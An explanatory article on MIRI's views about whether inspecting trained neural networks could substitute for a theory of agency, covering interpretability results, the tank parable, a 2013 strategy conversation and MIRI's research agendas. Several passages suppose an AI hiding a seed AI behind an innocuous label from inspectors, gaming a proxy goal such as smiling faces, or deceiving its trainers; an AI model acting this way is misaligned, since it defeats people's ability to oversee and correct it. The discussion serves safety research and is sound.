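# MIRI's views on neural network transparency as a substitute for agent theory

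## What transparency and agent theory meant

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of AI systems smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In December 2012 Singularity University bought the institute's annual conference, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. MIRI (2013) added that the new name suited a shift towards technical research. The funder Open Philanthropy later described that research as highly theoretical.

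MIRI's views on neural networks come from a few people who did not always agree. Yudkowsky is the earliest and best known of them. Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute around the time of the renaming. Nate Soares, now its president, succeeded him and wrote the institute's main research agenda with Benya Fallenstein, a staff mathematician. Jessica Taylor worked there on agent theory and machine learning. Evan Hubinger, who joined at the end of the decade, worked on how trained systems might deceive their trainers.

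Through the 2010s, people at MIRI argued that safe advanced AI needs a theory of how an ideal agent reasons. A rival hope is that developers could do without this theory by training a network and examining its internals to learn how it reasons.

### Weights, and why nobody writes the algorithm

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. It takes in numbers that represent words or pixels. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function (such as replacing negative values with zero), and passes the output to the next layer. Engineers choose how many layers there are and how they connect, but not the weights, which start out random.

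Gradient descent sets them. The engineers first define a loss, *L*, a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of training examples. Calculus then gives, for each weight *w*, the rate at which *L* would change if *w* went up a little. Each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η is a small number that fixes the size of the step. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times. Nothing in the rule mentions a method for solving the task. If the final weights carry out some sensible procedure, it is because the procedure gave a low loss, and no engineer need ever have thought of it.

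In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A video game character says a line because a programmer put it there, but when a language model picks one word over another, its makers cannot say precisely why. Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah with the remark that people grow these systems more than they build them. The systems are opaque in the sense that their developers can print out every weight but don't know what the numbers mean.

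### Transparency by design and by inspection

Designers can make a system readable by building it from parts whose meaning they know in advance. A decision tree for loans might check whether the applicant earns more than a certain amount, then whether she has missed a payment, and then give an answer. Anyone can follow those steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives decision trees and linear models as the standard examples of interpretability by design. However, a tree with a hundred thousand branches would be too large for a person to follow in practice.

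*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes MIRI's goal for agent theory as building agents "from the ground up." This meant having a theory of rational goal-pursuit precise enough that people could use it to construct a human-level system and have a good idea of how that system reasons internally.

Transparency by inspection, or interpretability, means working out what a network computes after it has been trained. Its weaker forms look for an explanation that fits the network's behaviour on tested inputs, but the explanation can be a just-so story and may fail on untested inputs, which are the worrying ones. Mechanistic interpretability is a stronger form that aims to recover the actual algorithm in the weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes one approach, reverse engineering, which breaks the network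 into components and then tries to identify what each component does.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) sits on the border between transparency and agent theory. It concerns networks whose training forces most weights to zero. The parts responsible for a given simple behaviour were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks of comparable quality. The designers chose a constraint that makes the networks easier to read, but gradient descent still found the algorithm, and people still had to look for it in the trained network. The method is therefore inspection with some help from design, and is far from building a system whose reasoning the designers specified.

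### Agent theory, by way of the digits of π

Agent theory, or agent foundations, is the mathematical study of how an idealised reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and reason about itself. The part aimed at safe AI was called "highly reliable agent design". Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists four problems under that heading, including logical uncertainty.

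A computer could determine whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but someone who hasn't run the computation should presumably assign that a probability of about one in ten. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. If the digit is a 7, that is a truth of arithmetic and follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same law forces the probability to zero. An ideal reasoner in standard probability theory therefore already knows every consequence of everything it knows.

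No real reasoner is like that, and this matters in practice. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of a program that must choose between two sorting methods for a particular dataset. Running both to see which is faster would defeat the purpose. The program needs a sensible guess about a computation it has not done, and probability theory does not explain what makes such a guess sensible.

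*Logical Induction* (2016), by five MIRI researchers including Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Soares and Taylor, offered a partial answer. It treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a belief of 30%. Traders trade against the market while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner counts as a good one if no trader whose strategy a computer can work out in polynomial time (roughly, without the running time growing exponentially) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

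That condition has many consequences. If the market prices "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every large *n*, a trader can sell one share of each. The trader collects 30 cents per share and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average gain of 20 cents a share without end, so the prices have to settle near 10 cents. Similarly, if the market prices "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" at 80 cents each, a trader can sell both, taking in $1.60 and owing at most a dollar. If the market kept offering bets like that, the trader would get rich, so the reasoner must learn to make the two probabilities sum to no more than one, even before it can run the programs.

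Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet the condition. They also called the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing resources and makes no decisions, and its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor guarantees on how long that takes.

This result describes what good reasoning under limited resources would be for any reasoner, and it does not refer to weights or training. MIRI argued separately that people who are confused about what reasoning and agency are cannot make a powerful reasoner safe, and it called the remedy "deconfusion". Rice and Manheim distinguish two ambitions that a theory of reasoning and agency might have. One is to make it possible to build at least one advanced system that people understand. The other, far more demanding, is to predict the behaviour of any advanced system, including a black-box network.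 Inspection differs from both because it studies a particular network that somebody has already trained.

### A small network that researchers did read

The classic success of inspection involved a toy network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, the design behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 wraps round from 150 to 37. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for 40,000 passes and tested it on the rest.

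The network soon got every training example right but failed on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then went through the weights to find out how the network was doing the sums. They concluded that it had arrived at this procedure:

1. The first set of weights turns the input *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which is the position of a hand on a dial, and does the same for *b*. The speed of the hand is *w* = 2π*k*/113, for a few whole numbers *k*.
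2. The middle of the network combines the two positions using the school identity cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and the matching one for sines. In effect it turns the hand by *a* and then by *b*.
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the last set of weights computes cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when *c* is correct.
4. The network adds up these scores over five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and favours the candidate with the highest total.

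The last step is necessary because, with a single *k*, some wrong answer would always score cos(2π/113), about 0.998, which is nearly a tie with the right answer. Each *k* has its near-ties at different wrong answers, so summing over several *k* separates the right answer from the others. No one had put trigonometry into the training, and the loss rewarded only correct sums and small weights.

The result is credible because the team tested it by replacing parts of the network with the formulas they believed those parts implemented. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 looked like simple trigonometric functions at a single frequency. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and did not change accuracy. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output made the network much worse. Removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss by 70%, which suggests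 that the rest was noise and not a second mechanism the team had missed. According to the theory, only ten directions in the middle layer's activity matter. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (about 4.73).

Inspection also revealed gradual progress that test scores had missed. Between roughly pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, the trigonometric mechanism formed steadily inside the network while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Someone who watched only the network's behaviour would have seen no improvement and then a sudden jump.

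Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that the task was tiny, the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and their measures apply only to small networks doing this one kind of sum.

Later work has also challenged their claim to have fully reverse engineered the network. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that some networks add the two dial positions together as points on a plane, instead of turning a hand as in the original account. The two methods became known as the Clock (turning) and the Pizza (adding). McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluded from a large number of trained networks that the Clock does not arise naturally,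 and that networks thought to use it also add the points. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, say that earlier work had not fully explained how the separate neurons combine into a correct answer, and offer their own account for a two-layer network. Yet *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the approach to multiplication, still treats addition as solved.

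The dials and the frequencies have held up, but later teams revised the central step of the algorithm, which combines *a* and *b*. So an explanation of a one-layer network on a task that everyone understands still needed correcting after it had passed unusually strict tests.

### Four questions

Arguments about whether inspection could replace agent theory tend to run several questions together.

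The opacity question is whether trained networks are unreadable and, if so, whether that is dangerous. Someone might accept that they are unreadable but doubt the danger, since people rely on many things they can't see inside, including other people's minds.

The feasibility question is whether anyone can understand a trained network well enough, and soon enough, to matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) identifies the field's central open question as whether techniques that work on small systems and narrow behaviours will scale to the largest models. Timing matters as much. Amodei bet strongly that people would be able to reliably diagnose advanced models within five to ten years, but in the same essay he worried that extremely capable systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

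The sufficiency question is whether such understanding would be enough to align a system without a theory of agency. The priority question is where researchers should put their effort.

One can consistently believe that transparency is feasible but not sufficient. Amodei compares interpretability to an MRI scan, which a doctor uses to diagnose a disease before prescribing a drug and scanning again. A hospital with perfect scanners but no drugs could diagnose diseases accurately but treat few of them.

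A further difficulty is that researchers need a standard for judging the procedures they find. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the procedure in the addition network as correct because everybody agrees on what addition modulo 113 is. If researchers had an equally complete description of a system that runs a company or does scientific research, they could not call it safe without also knowing which ways of reasoning and which goals are safe, including in situations that have not come up yet. On this view, the theory of agency supplies that knowledge, and inspection alone does not.

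People who think transparency is sufficient will reply that engineers don't need a complete theory of agents. Doctors spot tumours without a general theory of health, and engineers who could read a network might just as readily spot a plan to deceive them, retrain the network, and look again. The disagreement then depends on whether people could recognise dangerous patterns without a theory of them, and whether retraining would remove those patterns or move them somewhere harder to see.

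None of this determines whether inspection or theory should take priority. A researcher who thinks inspection is far from sufficient might still spend a career on it if companies are building neural networks and the theory looks decades away.

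## MIRI's writing on opaque and readable AI up to 2013

Yudkowsky (2006) drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* before the institute was renamed MIRI. Oxford University Press published it in 2008 as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it he told a story about a neural network whose makers were misled, as they could see its answers but not how it reached them.

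### The tank story

The US Army wants a network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train the network on half of each set until it classifies all 100 training photos correctly. To check that it hasn't just memorised them, the researchers test it on the 100 photos they held back, and it gets those right too. They hand it to the Pentagon, which soon returns it because it does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

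The network's success on the held-back photos ruled out memorisation, since random guessing would get all 100 right only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. But the test could not show whether the network had learned to detect tanks or cloudy weather, because the two went together in every photo the researchers had. More photos from the same days would not have helped. Yudkowsky thought this kind of failure was especially dangerous because the system seems to work as long as its circumstances stay the same.

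The LessWrong post *Machine learning and unintended consequences* describes the story as a warning against using examples to teach an advanced AI its goals. If trainers show an AI many outcomes that people like, it might learn some other feature that those outcomes share. The researchers in the story could have caught their mistake by photographing a tank in sunshine, but only if someone had suspected that the weather mattered. Someone who could read the network might have noticed, even without that suspicion, that it was responding to the brightness of the sky.

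The story is probably false. When Yudkowsky reprinted part of the chapter in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he noted that the story might be apocryphal and that he couldn't find a first-hand report, but he maintained that people who build neural networks have to deal with this type of failure. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions going back to 1992. In some the network detects the weather, and in others the time of day or how a laboratory developed the film. In the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 version, the tanks are in sunshine and the empty woods are under cloud, the reverse of Yudkowsky's version.

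The most likely origin of the tank story is a remark by the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who described it in an email. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes the email. About half a century before writing it, Fredkin heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. He stood up and said that the tank picture had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, but he was guessing. A real project at the company Philco-Ford looked for tanks in aerial photographs around that time, but its published paper and the later recollections of its leader, Laveen Kanal, mention no such failure. Its preliminary studies had considered a processing step that removes overall brightness. Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why nobody could check.

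In a better-documented case from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. When they showed people explanations of its individual decisions, almost all of them worked out that snow was the cue. This is better evidence than the tank story that inspection helps, although the researchers had planted the fault themselves and it was a simple one.

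Two critics questioned how much the parable showed. Bill Hibbard, who read a draft, argued that the analogy does not apply in general to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The philosopher Colin Allen, replying to the 2012 reprint, remembered hearing the story more than 25 years earlier and said that it hardly enlightened anyone. He wanted to know whether advanced AI would come from explicit, top-down reasoning or implicit, bottom-up processes, because the two would probably fail in different ways. His complaint is fair, because a warning about a tank classifier gives an engineer little idea of what to build instead.

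### An auditor at the bank

Yudkowsky's second example came closer to answering that. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studied risks from advanced AI, had agreed to write about machine ethics for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* and contacted Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky later recalled that the ethical problems of existing software seemed neither interesting nor complicated to him, so he used a hypothetical one. A bank forbids its loan software to use race, but the software systematically rejects black applicants anyway because it uses something that correlates with race. He added, with few clear details, that something similar later happened. The example appeared in their paper, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence".

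Suppose the software is given each applicant's income, debts, payment history and place of birth. In the bank's old records, people born in one poor and mostly black district defaulted more often. Training favours whatever predicts default, so a decision tree and a neural network will both tend to use place of birth.

An auditor who has the tree can take one rejected application and follow it down:

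1. Is the applicant's income above the threshold? Yes.
2. Has she missed a payment? No.
3. Was she born in that district? Yes, so reject.

The auditor now knows the reason and can confirm it by finding applicants who gave the same first two answers but were born elsewhere and got their loans. She also knows which question to remove, and she should check whether another stand-in for race, such as the applicant's school, replaces it when the bank retrains the tree.

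She can print every weight in the network and still not understand its decisions. Each unit in the first layer mixes place of birth with income and debts, and later layers mix the mixtures, so no single weight corresponds to a rule like "reject people from this district". She can still submit pairs of applications that differ only in place of birth, which works if she thinks to test that field. If the network relies on a combination of fields that are harmless individually, she has to guess the combination, which she wouldn't need to do with the tree. A form with 30 fields has 435 pairs of fields and 4,060 triples.

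Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that it may be nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, a complicated neural network reached its judgments. They thought decision trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables joined by probabilities) were much easier to inspect.

Decision trees can also be hard to read. In October 2013 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt pointed out to Yudkowsky that a branch of a tree may test a weighted sum, such as 0.4 × income − 1.3 × debts + 0.7 × years at the same address, and that reading the sum tells you little unless you know what it stands for. Yudkowsky said that a single tree is easy to read, but that programmers who combine many trees need new tools to see what is going on. A decision tree is easier to audit when it has few steps and the auditor already knows what each one means, and not every decision tree meets those conditions.

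### Muehlhauser's "common view"

Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, took up the general question in August 2013 in a MIRI post, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He said that the field's consensus was hard to identify, so he would summarise "one common view" to raise complications. The post was not a statement of MIRI's official position. When he announced it on LessWrong, he added that the view was not universal and invited readers to say which parts were wrong or did not apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person.

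On the common view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and people who can also see how it works can check it in further ways, but the most capable methods tend to be the hardest to read. Muehlhauser took this trade-off mainly from Nusser's 2009 work on safety-related applications, in which neural networks predict accurately but are hard to interpret, while rule systems, decision trees and linear models are readable but usually predict less well. He also cited a graph of several methods that showed the same pattern, calling it a tiny sample but saying the trend holds more broadly. He wrote that reliability should come before capability in safety-critical systems, and above all in AGI.

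He treated transparency as a matter of degree. The human brain is mostly a black box, because we can observe its inputs and outputs but know little about what happens in between. In a footnote he added that a complete copy of a brain running on a computer would also be mostly a black box, even though every bit of it would be in a searchable database. A trained network is likewise mostly a black box, even though we can inspect its weights.

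Muehlhauser then went through three families of methods, starting with machine learning, which he thought was among the less transparent. He quoted one safety researcher as saying that a network's behaviour is spread across its weights in a way that means little to an observer. He listed deep learning separately, as another popular technique that tends to be opaque.

But Muehlhauser reported that some researchers were trying to make networks more readable by extracting rules from them. They aim to turn the weights into statements that use ordinary human concepts, such as "if the road is wet and the speed is high, brake early", and then run a formal safety analysis on the statements. The analysis applies to the extracted rules rather than to the network that drives the car, so if the two match only on the cases used to extract the rules, it guarantees nothing about other cases. He called these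 methods fairly primitive but thought that further research could make them more useful. A footnote mentions another technique, which finds the input that would most strongly activate a particular node in a network. This is inspection in the later sense, although on a very small scale.

Evolutionary algorithms make random changes to candidate solutions, recombine them and keep the ones that score well. As with gradient descent, nobody writes the method that the resulting program uses. These programs are often long, with irrelevant pieces attached to the part that solves the problem, and finding that part by hand can be almost impossible.

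Logical methods ranked as the most transparent. Programmers write the system's knowledge as statements with exact meanings, so others can check them for contradictions. Some logical systems also allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. Chip makers use it (an error in an Intel chip cost the company $500 million), and engineers have applied it to flight controls, pacemakers and operating systems.

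Muehlhauser gave the limits of formal verification nearly as much space as its successes. Citing John Fox, who worked on safety in AI, he noted that a proof is only as good as the designers' ability to foresee the conditions in which the system will run. Users make mistakes, hardware fails, and events occur that the specification doesn't cover. Verification is also expensive. Engineers on the CICS project, one of its best-known applications, used formal techniques on only about a tenth of the system.

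So even the most readable kind of AI is guaranteed only to match its specification. Somebody still has to know what to specify, and MIRI thought people didn't understand what that was for a system that reasons about the whole world.

Muehlhauser suggested that, on the common view, funders could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque methods more transparent. He called this differential technological development, which means speeding up safer technologies relative to riskier ones. He did not say which of the two investments deserved more. The second is now called interpretability research, so in 2013 MIRI's executive director was already describing it as reasonable to fund, at least on the view he was reporting.

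### Three open questions, and some readers

Muehlhauser's first open question was about scale. A system of 200 logical rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he asked whether the same would hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes, since one can at least ask the Bayesian network how probable something is. A reader objected that this assumes you know which node represents the thing you are asking about, and another replied that such networks can also answer questions that match no single node. Muehlhauser had conceded in a footnote that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept might be no clearer than a large neural network.

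One commenter suggested that if transparency doesn't help with sufficiently complex systems, designers might do better to drop it as a goal and make results easy to check instead, as it is easier to verify that a list is sorted than to sort it. Another said that reading source code misleads reviewers, because variable names suggest what the code is for, so serious testing from outside is better.

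The best reply used quicksort, a standard sorting program, as its example. In tests on 1,000 large random lists, quicksort will look fast every time, because its running time usually grows roughly as *n* log *n* for a list of *n* items. For a few rare lists, the time grows as *n*². With a million items, that is about 10¹² steps instead of 20 million, or 50,000 times slower. Someone who studies how the program works can construct such a list on purpose and use it to bring the system down. The outside tester answered that serious testing would include more than random lists. He is surely right about quicksort, since programmers know which lists are bad. But if nobody understands a system, the tester doesn't know which inputs are bad.

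Muehlhauser's second question was whether the categories are real. Logic and Bayesian networks can express the same probabilistic model of the world, so knowing which one a programmer used may not tell you how readable the result is.

The third question was how much a system's transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the interface people use to look at it. He mentioned Iran Air Flight 655, which US forces shot down partly because a warship's missile system had an unclear display. This question leaves the most room for neural networks to become more transparent, because if readability depends largely on tools, better tools than those available in 2013 might make networks less opaque. One commenter's definition of transparency almost ruled this out. He took transparency to mean being able to write proofs about a system, and argued that even the best training tool would produce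 a black box unless it also supplied a formal model of the network, in which case there would be no reason to run the network.

Another commenter asked how sure Muehlhauser was that a transparent program could be powerful enough to be a friendly AI. This was a serious problem for anyone who hoped to rely on readable methods, because they are commonly assumed to be weaker.

### The October 2013 conversation

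On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three people who had doubts about MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later head of Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements. Steinhardt drafted it, and Yudkowsky supplied his own wording for several of his views that he felt the draft put poorly. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is an edited paraphrase, so its wording may not match what the participants said.

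Yudkowsky explained why MIRI wanted to begin from the ground up. He wanted a Friendly AI, his term for a very capable AI whose goals are good for people and remain so as it changes itself. He said he didn't know of any technique that could turn a powerful engine "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI, and he wasn't sure how one would work. He thought it might be possible, but that counting on it was too optimistic. He already preferred to design such a system from the start, a year before MIRI's formal research agenda and five years before its plan for new transparent foundations. Muehlhauser added that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably a massive kludge of machine learning and other narrow methods, very unlike what someone thinking about safety from the beginning would build.

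Amodei wondered whether opaque parts were dangerous at all. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put, say, a Google vision system that had learned statistically, much as a neural network does, inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, if people understood the learning algorithm and the part only formed beliefs and made no decisions. He reasoned that an AI that thinks things fall upwards will soon discover its mistake through experience, whereas the rest of the system has no way to notice a bad goal. He was more nervous about opaque parts that choose actions, and most nervous about parts that let the AI modify itself. He called existing statistical machine learning fine, but said the same algorithms would worry him much more on a computer the size of the moon.

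Yudkowsky's example of how an opaque goal fails was an AI that makes people happy because it can only succeed by making them smile. Once it can produce smiling faces directly, it covers everything with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because an AI that could reliably make people smile would need a detailed understanding of people, and it would be odd for such an AI to have so crude a goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happy people and smiling faces, and that the programmers were the ones who had misunderstood, because they had only watched its behaviour. He said that the less they could see of its internals, the more ways it could break without warning.

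This is the same problem as in the tank story, with a more capable machine. He trusted statistical guarantees for repeated samples from the same distribution, but he did not think a superintelligence's actions would come from the distribution its makers had tested.

The main dispute was over how hard it would be to examine an AI's internal state. Steinhardt and Amodei thought this should not be too difficult for a question-answering AI. Yudkowsky thought that researchers usually find a method that performs well, try afterwards to understand it, and use it anyway if that proves hard. Steinhardt answered that performance and understanding go together, because getting a program to work requires debugging it, which requires some insight into what it is doing.

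They also disagreed about the state of neural networks. Yudkowsky asked whether the old networks that nobody understood hadn't lost out, and Steinhardt told him that neural networks were the hottest thing around. Both thought that researchers had come to value transparent internals. This proved too hopeful, since over the following decade developers built enormous language models without being able to explain them.

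Earlier in the conversation Yudkowsky had said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the linchpin of the whole debate. Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore rested partly on a guess about how feasible transparency was, which later research could test.

He told Amodei, "You don't get FAI [Friendly AI] just from putting more effort into transparency." He said extra effort would be enough only if the nature of AI itself made transparency easy.

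Yudkowsky gave one of his reasons in an example about malaria. People ask an AI to design a protein factory that will help cure the disease, and the design also contains the seed of a second AI. Amodei said that tools for printing out the AI's internal state should reveal this, and that people could also ask the AI what it expected to happen in later years. Yudkowsky replied that the seed might carry a label like "malaria curing efficiency modulator" and that the readout might be too difficult to follow. He said that a sample from the AI's millions of daily goals would be gibberish, and that an English translation would run to five pages because the AI would also have to explain its concepts. He worried that all transparency would have to pass through the AI's own goal-directed reasoning, so the people checking the system would depend on its account of itself.

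That objection is strong against asking an AI to explain itself, but weaker against examining its weights directly. Researchers later worked out how a small network adds without relying on the network to explain itself. The participants in 2013 mostly had in mind a readout that the AI would help produce.

Yudkowsky also thought that a mature theory of Friendly AI would let builders know what they gain by having people check each part of the AI and when they have checked enough. Inspection would be one component of a designed system, and builders would use the theory to choose what to inspect.

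Karnofsky wanted the effort to go into understanding an AI's readout instead of working out friendliness in advance. He thought this might be possible and, if so, would be much safer, so it ought to be one of the main topics of discussion. He also thought the hard philosophical problems could wait until better AI tools could help solve them. Yudkowsky feared that there might be no time left to use such tools once they existed.

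Muehlhauser's reasons for MIRI's recent turn to technical research were more practical. Nobody else was doing the work, it attracted very able people, and academics took it more seriously than they took strategy research. He was comparing technical research with strategy research, not interpretability, so his answer doesn't show how MIRI would have compared interpretability with agent theory.

Late in the conversation, Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky whether anything could still go wrong with an AI that worked exactly as Karnofsky wanted and was as transparent as he liked. Karnofsky said that the wrong person might get hold of it. Yudkowsky asked what else could go wrong, but Steinhardt objected that this was getting far ahead of the problem, and the conversation moved on.

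## Transparency in the research agendas of 2014 and 2016

About a year after the October 2013 conversation, MIRI published a technical report making its case for starting from theory. In the report, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (retitled in 2016), Soares and Fallenstein argued that people should work out mathematically what a smarter-than-human system ought to do before anyone builds one.

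### Why passing the tests is not enough

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary algorithm for making an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. The circuit it found used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit met the requirement but would presumably have failed in a room without computers. The algorithm would never have found the trick on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

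Soares and Fallenstein took this as a small example of what a capable search process does in the real world. It can use anything within reach, including things the designers left out of their model. Testers check the conditions they think of, but a superintelligent system could find plans its programmers never imagined, and a single failure might be catastrophic. So they thought that extensive testing plus a gut feeling that the system will keep working was not enough, and that people also need a formal understanding of why it should behave well.

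They divided this understanding into knowing precisely what problem the system should solve and knowing precisely why a particular practical system can be expected to solve it. They said that researchers could begin on the first part immediately, but that the second has to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted someone to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon did for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He reasoned that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a program lists every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then works backwards from the wins and losses. No computer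 can build the whole tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what a practical program is approximating. For example, a program that looks six moves ahead and then estimates who is winning is a shortened version of Shannon's search.

The chess analogy supports the first part of their definition better than it supports the need for a theory of search. Chess programmers could have managed for a long time without Shannon, but they had to know what checkmate is. If a program that nobody understands wins a thousand games, people can reasonably conclude that it plays well, because the rules define winning and a lost game does little harm. There is no agreed definition of winning for a powerful AI, and a loss could be very harmful.

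### What the 2014 agenda covered

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could start on at once, that few others were studying, that bore on alignment in particular, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. They arrived at six areas, of which the first four make up highly reliable agent design:

- Realistic world-models: how should a system learn about a world that it is part of, and how can its goals refer to things in that world?
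- Decision theory: what makes a decision good? Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's choice fixed and recommends betrayal. But the copies always choose alike, so both would do better by cooperating.
- Logical uncertainty, the problem of the unknown digit of π.
- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how can a system trust a smarter successor? It can't predict everything the successor will do, because then the successor would not be smarter.
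- Error tolerance: how can designers build a system that lets people correct it? A test case is a system that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no reason to cause or prevent the press.
- Value specification: how can a system learn what people want? Their example of failure is much like Yudkowsky's smiling faces.

Soares and Fallenstein did not discuss inspecting trained networks, either as part of the solution or as an alternative to it. They came closest in a problem about diamonds. Suppose designers want a system to make as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. The system has learned its own model of the world. To score an outcome, someone must find what in that model corresponds to a carbon atom, and if the model describes the world in terms of quantum physics, it may have no separate item for each atom. Interpretability researchers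 also want to know which part of a learned system represents which thing, but the purpose here is to give the system a goal, not to let people check its reasoning.

They also wrote that systems built from "poorly understood heuristics" might reach superintelligence, but that people would be unlikely to align them afterwards. They did not consider whether people could come to understand the heuristics after training. Under their two-part definition, reading a trained network would help only with the second part, which suggests that they would not have accepted inspection as a substitute for agent theory, although they never said so.

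The 2014 agenda's silence on inspection is only weak evidence that MIRI thought little of it. The agenda also leaves out program verification, which it calls absolutely crucial, mainly because other people were already working on it.

MIRI had explained its choice of work more fully in a blog post that August. The post divides safety research into verification research, which develops ways to check that a system matches its specification, and requirements research, which works out what the specification should be. The first item it lists under verification research is new tools for making AI systems more transparent to inspection. MIRI said that it mostly did requirements research, because it expected this to improve its understanding of the whole problem and because few others were doing it.

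MIRI called the two kinds complementary. As in Muehlhauser's 2013 post, the argument was that verification is only as good as the specification, and that clear mathematical models should make it easier to design systems that are transparent enough to verify. However, the August post's example of transparency was about boosting rather than reading weights. Boosting combines many weak predictors, and engineers adopt it because it works on some set of problems. MIRI wanted to know when and why such methods work, perhaps by proving limits on their errors. That knowledge could still leave engineers unable to say what a particular trained network had learned.

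### An agenda for machine learning

In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team (Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time for at least a year on a new question: what if methods similar to present-day machine learning succeed in creating AGI?

In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk, Taylor listed the assumptions behind this work: future systems would resemble stronger versions of current ones, AGI would arrive fairly soon, perhaps within a couple of decades, and it was a good idea to build AI for limited tasks, such as curing cancer, instead of AI that pursues human values in general. She was not confident that all of these were true. In a discussion under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, a MIRI researcher called the scenario relatively pessimistic because there might be little time left and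 the technology might be no more principled than deep learning.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues published the agenda itself, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, that July. It describes eight problems. Five concern systems that act largely on their own. These problems include how to make a system finish a job without going to extremes, and how to make it build a house without tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials. The other three concern keeping people involved in the system's decisions.

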